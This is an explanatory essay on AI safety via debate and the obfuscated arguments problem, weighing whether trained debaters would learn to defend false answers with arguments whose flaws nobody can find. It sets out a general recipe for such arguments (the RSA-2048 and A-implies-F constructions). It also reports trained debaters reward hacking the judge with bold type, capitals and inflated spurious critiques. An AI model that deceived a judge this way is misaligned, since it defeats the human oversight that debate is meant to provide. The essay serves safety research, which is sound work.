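# Whether trained AI debaters would behave like worst-case obfuscating adversaries

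## Debate training and the obfuscated arguments problem

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions too hard for their supervisors to check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and both learn from rewards based on the judge's verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a supervisor who could not find an error alone would recognise it once a capable opponent pointed it out.

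In debate training, a dishonest debater can sometimes build an argument with an error that nobody can find in reasonable time, even when both debaters can tell that the conclusion is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they disagree about whether AI debaters would learn to make such arguments from ordinary training.

### The debate game

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to leave the other's false statements unchallenged. The debaters choose their own answers, and both may give the same one if they think it's the one they can best defend.

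Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but didn't need to because a debater raised the issue. The exchange stays short because each reply addresses a single point, without covering the beaches or the average temperatures.

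All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree, and one debate is one path down it. In an interview with Filan (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes describes one debater as having the tree in its head while the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, the rest of the tree is probably sound too, but only if the searcher is good. Barnes adds that one transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised the criticisms that mattered, which is what the training is for.

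Recent training experiments use an asymmetric form of debate, in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic argues against it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how such a debate might go for software. The proposer submits a large change to a program. The critic objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input, and the proposer defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge can quickly look up the version number without having read the change.

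The whole scheme proposed by Irving and colleagues depends on the claim that in the debate game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true is an empirical question to be settled case by case.

### How the verdict changes the model

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to turn verdicts into behaviour. A language model gives every possible output some probability. During training it samples several outputs for the same prompt, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and the training program then nudges the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour) so that outputs with above-average reward become more likely and the rest less likely. Each nudge is a gradient update, because the gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises an output's probability fastest. In its simplest form the change is

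Δθ ∝ (r − b) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

where θ stands for the weights, x for the prompt, y for the sampled output, πθ(y | x) for the probability the model gave that output, r for its reward and b for the average reward on that prompt. The formula has no term for why an output scored well. Nor does an output that the model never samples have any direct effect on it, however well it would have scored.

In debate, r comes from the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is a current example from Google DeepMind, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers used self-play, training one model in both roles with a different prompt for each. A weaker, fixed model served as judge. They sampled its verdict eight times per debate and rewarded each role with its share of the votes, so if six votes went to the proposer,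 the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Roughly half of each batch trained the model as proposer and half as critic, and both halves updated the same weights.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter post on the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest. A dishonest critic is therefore tolerable, as long as its attacks still push the proposer towards correct answers. The most important failure is a dishonest proposer that keeps winning.

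### What the 2018 theorem assumed

Much of the early optimism about debate came from a result in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take. The field treats a problem as feasible, roughly, if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a polynomial-time procedure. Such a judge can decide problems in the class NP by checking a solution that someone else supplies, and can decide any problem in the class PSPACE by watching two debaters play perfectly over a polynomial number of moves. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

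For example, suppose a debate is about how many primes there are below 2²⁰⁰. The proposer states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false, and the critic names a half whose count is false. The proposer then splits that half in the same way, and after about two hundred rounds a single number remains. The judge can therefore rule on a range of about 10⁶⁰ numbers by doing some addition and one easy primality test.

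But the critic has to know the true count to name the false half, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues could cite takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a range of this size. The theorem assumes that the debaters can do this computation. That was reasonable for a first theorem, since the aim was to learn whether the judge would be the bottleneck, and Irving and colleagues said that they offered the result only as an analogy. Real models, however, have limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out that the original definition restricts the judge to polynomial time but puts no restriction on the debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of debate, now call the assumption too strong.

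### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose a proposer defends a false answer. It breaks the answer into subclaims that are meant to imply it, so at least one subclaim, or the inference from them to the answer, must be wrong. If the critic can locate the error, it challenges that part and the proposer breaks it down further. This repeats until the error is small enough for the judge to recognize.

An obfuscated argument prevents the critic from pointing to a specific error. The argument is large and contains only a few flaws, which neither debater can find with a reasonable amount of effort. Both may still know by some independent means that the conclusion is false. The critic can truthfully say that there is a mistake somewhere and that any particular step is probably correct, but this is a weak rebuttal. Random checks are also unlikely to help the judge. If one of a thousand steps is wrong, a judge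 who inspects twenty of them has a 2% chance of finding it.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), a post that set out the problem, explains it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes published as a factoring challenge. Fast tests can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors, so both debaters can easily know that RSA-2048 has factors. Finding them is far harder, and much of modern encryption has relied on that difficulty. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reported factoring a much shorter challenge number in September with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that 2,048-bit keys remain secure. At the end of that month, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but there is no public evidence for the claim,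 according to *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026). Even if RSA-2048 were factored, a longer number would serve the example just as well.

Now let the proposer assert that RSA-2048 has no prime factors besides itself. It picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and no factor above X, and therefore none at all. It chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to lie on either side. (To make the example exact, let both claims cover only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. Precisely one of its two primes lies in that range, so precisely one of the claims is false.)

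The critic knows that one of the proposer's two claims is false, but not which one. If it could reliably tell, it could repeat the test on smaller and smaller ranges and find the factor in about a thousand steps, which would break RSA-2048. So the critic guesses which claim to challenge, the proposer splits that range in two, and the critic guesses again. The chance that it is still challenging a false claim after k rounds is (1/2)ᵏ, or about one in a thousand after ten rounds. If the debate continues down to a single candidate, the judge does the division, finds that the number is not a factor, and rules for the proposer.

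The moves are the same as in the prime-counting debate, but in that debate the critic had unlimited computing power and knew which part to challenge. Here, neither the proposer nor the critic knows where the factor lies, so the proposer can use the trick without knowing more than the critic.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause problems in a real debate. The critic can give a short proof that its test for compositeness works, and might persuade the judge that a mistake in such a proof would be easy to find, whereas nobody should expect a debater to produce a factor on demand. They worry more about untidy subjects where the honest and dishonest arguments look alike, and report seeing such cases when people debated physics problems. A reply in the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the theory, argues that factoring has an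 unusually wide gap between knowing nothing and having the answer, while on many tasks a critic who puts in somewhat more effort makes somewhat more progress. The RSA example proves that obfuscated arguments are possible but is poor evidence about how common they are.

A judge could stop obfuscation by rejecting any long argument whose steps nobody has checked, but would then reject true conclusions too. Many honest arguments are also long and depend on every step, and a dishonest critic can claim that there must be an error somewhere in them, just as an honest critic does about an obfuscated argument. An honest proposer could respond by convincing the judge that the critic would have found a flaw if there had been one. Barnes and Christiano think that proposers often couldn't do this, because their confidence may come from experience with many similar problems, which is hard to convey in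 a debate.

Limiting the debaters' computing power weakens the theoretical result. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters are restricted to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. For these conclusions, someone can write out a complete argument of feasible length, and a checker who is allowed to flip coins can verify it in feasible time. Under the PSPACE result, the full argument could be exponentially long, because the debaters only had to show one path through it.

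*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* works through a two-level case, which can be illustrated with round numbers. Suppose the full argument, written in steps the judge can follow, has a million steps, divided into a thousand blocks of a thousand. The proposer writes a summary with one line per block, the critic picks the bad line, and the proposer expands only that block, for a total of two thousand steps. If the critic can't tell which line is bad, it has to open every block, and the summary no longer saves any work. The 2023 protocol avoids this problem by dropping summaries and having the proposer write out the entire argument for the critic to read, which is safe but infeasible for the largest arguments.

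### From possible arguments to trained debaters

None of this shows that training would produce a debater that obfuscates. The theory treats a dishonest debater as a worst-case adversary that plays the most damaging strategy its computing budget allows. Cryptographers reason about attackers in the same way, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explicitly follows their approach. A trained debater, by contrast, starts as a language model with certain habits, and gradient updates move it towards whichever of its attempts the judge rewarded. Obfuscation would take hold only if the model produced obfuscated arguments at least occasionally and they earned more reward than its other arguments at the time.

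Irving and colleagues (2018) believed that the best play in debate was honest. They listed as a separate hope that training could find such play, and noted that they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge on it. Their one experiment doesn't show whether it would, because the debaters were not trained. The judge was an image classifier that identified handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters, each committed to a digit in advance, chose the pixels. The debaters were a search program that ran 10,000 simulated continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, so the result concerns near-perfect play in a small game.

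A trained debater might argue honestly. It would give the answer it has most reason to believe, which could still be wrong, and point out real flaws in its opponent's case.

A trained debater might exploit the judge, winning through some weakness in whoever gives the verdict, such as a preference for length or confident language. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found their trained critic using bold type and capitals, and insisting that the judge had to rule against the proposer because of a catastrophic flaw. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic's objections grow longer until it won on almost every prompt. Such an objection to a correct answer, with no real flaw behind it, is a spurious critique. Judge exploits are a form of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. Barnes and Christiano saw similar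 behavior in human debaters, who dodged questions, or made an ambiguous statement early on and decided later what they had meant by it.

A trained debater might instead win by obfuscation. This can look much like a judge exploit, because in both cases a false claim wins. A patient judge who ignores capitals and bold type, and who knows as much as the debaters, would stop the exploit but would still be fooled by the false argument about RSA-2048. A critic with enormous computing power could find the factor and refute that argument, but the original judge would still be swayed by bold type. A word limit or a better judge may therefore fix judge exploits without fixing obfuscation.

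Some cases are harder to classify. A proposer might bury a mistake in forty pages that the judge won't read closely. If the critic can find the mistake in a minute but the judge ignores it when the critic points it out, the proposer has exploited the judge. If the critic could have found it but didn't look, the critic is badly trained. The argument is obfuscated only if a competent critic, searching as hard as its budget allows, would still fail to find the flaw.

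## The case for assuming that training would find obfuscation

One response to the obfuscated arguments problem is to assume that training would produce debaters that obfuscate, and to trust only forms of debate that are safe against them. The case for this rests partly on debates that OpenAI researchers held between people in 2019 and 2020, which convinced the researchers that a dishonest debater could obfuscate in plain English about ordinary physics puzzles. It also rests on a research method that Christiano, one of those researchers, later used, in which a training scheme counts as a failure as soon as somebody describes a plausible situation where it goes wrong.

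### People in place of models

The OpenAI team used people who knew a subject well as stand-ins for highly capable AI systems. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare training such systems to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. This would encourage lazy and incorrect answers, and so would rewarding an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics based on a layperson's judgment. If some set of rules reliably got good answers from human experts, designers could try similar rules on models, but it would be a bad sign for training models this way if the experts could beat every set of rules.

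In each debate, one person honestly defended the correct answer, while another defended a clearly worse one. The judge knew less physics than either and had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little calculation. One of them is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts.

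The team would run debates, work out how the dishonest side was winning, change the rules and try again. Debates in free text didn't work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. So the team made the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time. They also added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which answer would be convenient. These rules made it harder to dodge questions or shift the meaning of a word, but they didn't help with arguments too big for either debater to understand.

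Barnes ran into such an argument while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting out of two pipes. She believed that, without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But by Bernoulli's principle, the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster, which seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe and therefore a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was pretty sure that the Bernoulli argument was wrong but couldn't say where. The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge anyway. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to depend on that, because they wanted the judge to settle one small claim and doubted that weighing two large arguments would work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

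In August 2020, Barnes asked in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for volunteers to attack the debate rules. She wanted people who were good at physics, "very good at argumentation and deception", and convinced that some dishonest strategy ought to win. They would face trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI offered $30 an hour. The judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and had five minutes to judge the final round. Because online workers had earlier given poor judgments, Barnes and Christiano accepted only those who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected careful readers who would still find the debates hard.

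### The argument trees

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

Each example is a tree of questions, each with an honest and a dishonest answer. The main question is at the top, with subquestions below it chosen so that their dishonest answers together imply the dishonest answer to the main question. In one tree, the dishonest answer to the main question is "It speeds up", which follows from answering yes to two subquestions. Those answers follow from the answers to further subquestions, and so on down to claims that the judge can assess.

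Since the answer at the top is wrong, the tree must contain a mistake. Either some dishonest answer at the bottom is clearly worse than the honest one, or some set of lower answers doesn't imply the answer above it. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the mistake without checking every node. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half of the tree it was in. A reader of the post noticed that the honest debater had little to offer in the tree about the ball. It assigned probabilities that spread doubt evenly over the parts, as if it knew only that the conclusion was false.

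For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest arguments, which also grew quickly. One had around thirty nodes with less than half of it expanded. The other, about three icebergs, had more than twenty nodes when only one branch had reached a claim small enough to judge. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of these nodes, because whoever wrote the argument hadn't thought enough about what evidence was available. To fix this, the honest debater would have had to discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

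The two debaters barely disagreed about the individual claims at the bottom of the argument. The largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Such small differences matter because they compound. If an argument needs thirty independent steps, it has a 29% chance of being right when each step is 96% likely to be right, and a 74% chance when each is 99% likely.

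Barnes and Christiano looked for another sign that would identify obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments can show the same signs. A dishonest debater's argument doesn't reflect how it actually arrived at its belief, but an honest expert's argument may not either. Experts often reach an answer through intuition and shortcuts, then have to build a different argument for a layperson who doesn't share them. Length didn't separate the two kinds of argument because the honest ones were long too.

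Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might take too much computing power. Barnes and Christiano considered their only new finding to be that people debating in ordinary language could often create this situation in a way that seemed hard to distinguish from honest play. They took this as a hint that there might be "fairly general dishonest strategies", and that the problem might not be confined to special cases like factoring.

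### From the trees to trained models

Barnes and Christiano don't set out a full argument from these trees to the behaviour of trained debaters, but the steps are easy to supply:

1. Debate training rewards winning and nothing else.
2. There is a general strategy for defending false answers with arguments whose flaws the opponent can't locate.
3. These arguments don't look suspicious to the judge.
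4. Strong optimisation finds strategies that win.
5. So a debate protocol should be safe even against a debater that uses this strategy.

The claim about reward is true almost by construction, since the reward is computed from the judge's verdict. Barnes and Christiano expect the same problem with any incentive scheme for questions whose answers nobody can check, because it would tend to reward what sounds plausible to the supervisors over what the model believes.

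The general strategy they describe is to build the argument from subclaims that are about as likely to be true as false. Its generality matters a great deal for training, because a trick that worked only on questions about prime factors would rarely apply and so would rarely earn reward. A trick that worked on most hard questions could earn reward repeatedly, and each win would make it more likely in later debates.

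In the discussion under the post, Barnes says an obfuscated argument only has to avoid making the judge suspicious. It doesn't have to fool an expert, who may sense that an approach to a physics problem will get messy but be unable to justify this to the judge. A reader proposed that the honest debater respond by starting a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that it would fail for the same reason.

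In his 2021 interview with Barnes, Filan said the thinking behind the human tests was that if people can break a set of rules, AI systems definitely could. This is plausible for a capable system that is trying to break the rules, but it is less clear that optimisation during training would produce a system that tries to, or that does so by obfuscating.

The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates two situations that are easy to confuse. If an AI system is already searching for a plan that its human checkers will miss, it's little comfort that such plans are rare, because the system is looking for them. Training isn't a search for harmful models, so the risk depends on how common they are among the models it could produce. If they are rare, training will probably produce a harmless one.

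Gradient updates push the model towards whatever wins debates, but training would reinforce obfuscation only if the model first happened to try it and it won more often than the alternatives. The human experiments provide no evidence about either condition.

### Why plan for the worst case

A designer might accept all this and still want protection against obfuscating debaters, for reasons given in Christiano's later work. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes its research as a game between a builder, who proposes a way of training an AI system, and a breaker, who describes a case where it would fail. The builder may reply that the case is impossible or contradicts itself, and can ask the breaker for more detail to show this. If the builder can't show this, they need a new proposal. The training method is "not allowed to fail" in any case that could happen,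 however unlikely.

Christiano and colleagues' main example is an AI system that guards a diamond and could fool the cameras watching it. The builder suggests training a model to answer questions about what is really going on, using simple situations where people can check the answers, and hoping that it stays honest in complicated ones. The breaker replies that the model might learn to say what a person watching the video would believe. In the simple situations, this gives the same answers as honesty and earns the same score. They say it isn't obvious which of the two training would find, but they consider the possibility of dishonest answering reason enough to look for a better method.

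That work assumes for the sake of argument that debate functions well and asks what would still go wrong, so it doesn't play this game against debate. But it's clear how a round would go. The builder proposes debate, and the breaker describes a proposer that has learned to win with obfuscated arguments. To defend debate, the builder would have to show that training couldn't produce such a proposer, or that the critic would catch it. Saying that nobody has seen one yet wouldn't be enough.

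Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability will break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. Clear warnings might not come until the danger is very close. They also think worst-case research may be easier in some ways, since they can test ideas quickly on very simple examples without waiting for experiments on real models.

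Tests with people can't remove this worry. Barnes and colleagues say in a footnote that even if the OpenAI team had found rules that nobody could beat, they would still have been unsure whether the rules would hold against superhuman debaters. Barnes told Filan that she didn't expect anyone to be able to give strong assurance that rules would hold. She hoped for principled arguments that particular rules shut out whole classes of dishonest strategies, which would be better than reporting that people had tried to cheat and failed.

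Cryptographers reason in much the same way, as *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out. They design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, even though they know that usually nobody is listening, because a system that is safe in that case is also safe in milder ones. Someone who assumes the worst for this reason, unlike someone who predicts it, can admit that the scenario is far-fetched and still want to solve it. There is therefore still reason to make debate robust even if training turns out to be unlikely to produce obfuscation, although requiring this extra safety may rule out protocols that would have worked in practice.

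### What the human experiments established

Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had done, which was closer to fiddling around with people pretending to be models. The team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that a dishonest debater could reliably produce obfuscated arguments. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that somebody who practised would get good at writing them. Barnes didn't think others should necessarily be convinced, but she felt pessimistic and thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

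When the reader of the December post asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, Barnes answered "Not systematically". This is a serious gap, because an argument is only obfuscated if a competent critic can't find the flaw with reasonable effort, and the team relied mostly on their own impression of that. Perhaps a better physicist would have spotted the mistake in the Bernoulli argument within a minute. Barnes and Christiano also don't report how often the screened judges accepted obfuscated arguments, so the claim that judges can't tell them from honest ones is also based largely on the team's own interpretation.

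All the published trees are about physics, and it's hard to know how far they generalise. Barnes said in the interview that some arguments about mechanics looked a bit fishy to her because she knew that reasoning about energy is usually simpler than reasoning about forces. She said she would have had no idea what a reasonable argument about quantum physics looks like. Judges may therefore be least able to spot bad arguments in the subjects where supervisors most need help. That is a reasonable guess, but the team didn't test it.

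A bigger problem for predicting what training does is that these human debaters set out to deceive. The rules gave one of them a wrong answer to defend, and Barnes recruited people who already believed that dishonesty could win. They could read the rules, look for weaknesses and plan how to exploit them. A model in training gets a reward after each debate and gradually does more of whatever earned it. If the model is free to choose its answer, it may also discover that the correct one is easier to defend, whereas the dishonest human debaters could not choose the correct answer.

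Even these determined debaters didn't need obfuscation at first. They won by dodging questions and using words ambiguously. Long arguments became the main worry after the team changed the rules to stop this. Barnes and Christiano say it is less obvious how much obfuscation helps the dishonest side in free-text debates, where that side has so many other tactics.

On the other hand, Barnes suggested in the discussion under the post that AI systems might be capable of obfuscation even though humans aren't naturally very good at it. In that case, a larger and more careful experiment with people could have missed the problem and given false comfort.

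## The case that trained debaters would mostly argue honestly

People can accept that obfuscated arguments exist and still think trained debaters would probably make few of them. Some argue that a dishonest case is hard to build, or that an honest one is easier to defend. Others expect training to start from a model that already gives fairly honest answers. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

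### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

Irving and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, with a game about a photograph. Two players see the photograph and argue about whether it shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal one pixel per game. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and the honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar can't agree, so he says it's a blade of grass beside a dog. The honest player answers that a blade of grass would leave green at the top or bottom of a certain thin rectangle, and there isn't any. Each new lie has to fit more of the picture, until the players disagree about a single pixel and the honest player reveals it. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge when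 the players knew what they were doing.

Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits also supports this. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its story during the game. With four pixels the gap was larger, 85.2% against 59.7%. Most of the lies that still succeeded involved the digits 8 and 9. They attribute this to a rule that let players reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player couldn't show a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

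In both games the honest player sees the whole picture and knows exactly where the lie fails. Irving gave a harder example in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview. A debater claims that quantum computers can solve every problem in NP, which Irving takes to be false. The honest debater asks for an algorithm. The liar can either admit to having none, and probably lose, or make one up. The honest debater then questions the invented algorithm until the dispute is about some algebra that the judge can check with software.

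But this last step works only if the honest debater can find the mistake, and an obfuscated argument would prevent that. Irving described a similar difficulty in the same interview. If there is only one black swan in the world, a debater who denies that black swans exist may win because the opponent is too weak to find it. He said that the case for short debates depends heavily on very strong debaters, and that the whole scheme rests on large assumptions.

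Barnes described to Filan a scoring rule meant to reward the debater who knows where the mistake is. For example, two physicists might each say that the other has made an error, in front of a judge who can't follow either of them. Under the rule, a debater loses a little of its score each time it chooses which claim to examine next. An honest debater who knows where the error is will reach it in a few steps and regain the points it lost. A dishonest debater keeps losing points as it searches for an error that isn't there. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument also loses points as it searches, because it doesn't know where to look.

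The 2018 paper describes a similar problem. In a debate about the likely outcome of a partly random process, a dishonest proposer can choose the random events so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable, just as no single toss in a run of a hundred heads is suspicious. Sometimes the critic could point to a statistic that drifts in an implausible way, but Irving and colleagues didn't believe that such a statistic would always exist, and they left the problem open. They also suggested letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They expected this to make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute", but obfuscation depends on that gap between discovering a lie and refuting it.

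Their other doubts are about judges, who may hold on to a false belief whatever the critic says, or fail to follow a technical dispute. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Irving wrote with Amanda Askell, suggests that debate may help judges above some threshold of ability reach better conclusions than they could alone, but amplify the biases of weaker judges. It also says that if well-matched debaters overlook important arguments, the answers will get worse, but misleading the judge may still be a losing strategy. Irving and colleagues had expressed much the same hope about imperfect play in 2018 and called it far from a solid argument.

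### Barnes's reasons for hope in 2025

The obfuscated arguments problem made Barnes pessimistic about debate in 2021. In June 2025, she commented on prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed so that debaters would not benefit from obfuscation. She admired the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious the problem was. She then listed some ways the problem might be rare in practice.

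Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for arbitrary claims. This would undercut the recipe for constructing them that Barnes and Christiano published in 2020. To defend an answer, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help prove the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to prove almost anything.

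Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Let F be the false claim, and let A be a statement that neither debater can tell is true or false. The proposer argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these is false: the second if A is true, and the first if A is false. The proposer can split each of them again using two more uncertain statements, which gives four claims. Only one of the four is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. After k rounds there are 2ᵏ claims, and still only one is false.

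In 2025 Barnes said it was definitely plausible that this recipe doesn't work, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. Barnes didn't spell out those assumptions in the comment, but one obvious weak point is that the recipe needs a steady supply of statements about which the critic can only guess. Someone who understands a subject knows many connected things about it, and a false statement will often clash with one of them. Suppose the critic can pick the false branch 90% of the time. It will then follow the error through all ten rounds in 35% of debates, compared with 0.1% if it guesses. A proposer that loses a third of its debates this way might do better by defending the true answer. A vague sense of where the error lies is not enough, though, because a critic that is right 60% of the time at each branch will follow the error through ten rounds in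 only 0.6% of debates.

The other possibility is that for most things the debaters know, there is an honest argument that is compact and stable. A compact argument is short enough to go through, and a stable one still holds despite small errors in the probabilities given to its parts. An honest debater could then win by presenting such an argument. Irving expressed a similar intuition in the Future of Life Institute interview, saying that if a very smart person had a better way to make a decision, he would expect them to be able to explain it to him, and wouldn't expect to have to take it on faith.

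Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find but might be rare. She mentioned one of Christiano's, about a model that learns to translate a language without seeing translations. Such a model may know what a phrase means because one reading fits an enormous number of sentences, and there may be no short way to show this to a judge who doesn't speak the language. Irving's example was a forecaster who has looked at all the past weather and feels that it will rain tomorrow. He thought debate would need some way to handle this kind of knowledge, and might not be competitive with other methods without one.

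Barnes also reconsidered the human debates of 2019 and 2020. She said the honest debaters may have struggled because they used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. A thirty-step argument fails if any step is wrong. But if a debater has five independent pieces of evidence, each with an 80% chance of pointing the right way, a judge who goes with the majority will be right 94% of the time, because the majority is still right when two pieces mislead. Real evidence is seldom this independent, and the judge would also have to recognise when it is.

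The physics questions may have made things worse. Barnes told Filan that the iceberg problem was deceptively tricky and people get very confused about it. A model with a better grasp of mechanics might have found a simple argument where the human debaters had only a long one. She also suggested that debate training could make honest arguments easier to give. People may discard their reasoning after using it because they have rarely needed to keep it, whereas a model rewarded for explaining itself might learn to reason in ways it can explain. But the reward is for convincing the judge, so the model could equally learn to produce good explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answer.

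However, an honest argument can apparently be hard to win with, even when the debater knows the subject well. Irving described an informal debate about quantum computing in which he argued for the truth. The judge misunderstood the question near the start and nobody noticed, which made the honest side's case harder to argue for the rest of the debate. Irving concluded that judges should interact more with the debaters.

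Barnes also hoped for a protocol that could identify arguments in which the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. It could accept the proof of a primality test, whose steps the debaters can judge quickly, and reject the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048. Having such a protocol wouldn't show that debaters are honest under the current rules.

### Starting from a model that is already useful

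Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a different reason for optimism in his reply to Barnes. He said that anyone who has worked with current models already has strong grounds to expect them to keep generalising usefully from questions with checkable answers to looser ones, such as which experiment to run next to test a debate protocol. If he is right, debate only has to make fairly good answers more reliable, rather than produce good answers from nothing. Pfau thought debate's practical value would depend on how many resources that takes.

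This claim is about the starting policy, the model from which debate training begins. It is weaker than it may sound, because a model can give useful answers to loose questions and still change once its reward depends on winning arguments. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also cautions that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best. Such a model would look honest wherever people's judgment is good, but it might not stay honest on the questions debate is for, where people's unaided judgment isn't good enough.

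Pfau called it a priority to study whether compact, stable arguments are common, and he proposed a test. The debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook's proof of theorem X and debate whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is correct but uses unusual methods, so checking the mathematics won't settle the dispute. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like here, which makes his test difficult for Barnes's hope.

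Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, was more undecided. Shah (2021), in *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, wrote that he wasn't sure whether to expect obfuscated arguments to be a problem in practice. He felt that they could be, but that whatever techniques researchers use for robustness (keeping a model's behaviour good on unusual or hostile inputs) should be able to deal with them. He described himself as very confused about it and wanted more work. His guess that the problem can be fixed doesn't imply that debaters will be honest without a fix. One common robustness technique is to find inputs on which a model fails and train it on them. To do this for obfuscated arguments, trainers would have to use questions whose answers they already know and hope that the training carries over to other questions.

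### What happens if one of the claims is false

Irving and colleagues' argument requires dishonesty to be difficult and honesty to be defensible, but it doesn't require the model to start out honest. In one of their reasons for optimism, two debaters begin by playing at random and improve by beating each other. Barnes thinks either difficult obfuscation or short honest arguments might be enough to make the problem rare. Pfau relies mainly on the starting model, and Shah doesn't commit himself to any of these claims.

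It would help most if true answers usually had compact honest arguments. The judge could then refuse to accept long, fragile arguments and lose few true answers, and obfuscation would earn nothing, however easy it was. For questions without such arguments, Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who says that the question can't be settled and successfully defends that position. They warned that debate would be useless if that position always won.

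If compact arguments are rare, the difficulty of finding obfuscated arguments does much less to favor honesty. A proposer that can't find an obfuscated argument may still be unable to win with an honest one, because a dishonest critic can cast doubt on a long, true argument without any search. The proposer might then learn to give whatever answer is easiest to defend, or to win by exploiting some weakness of the judge.

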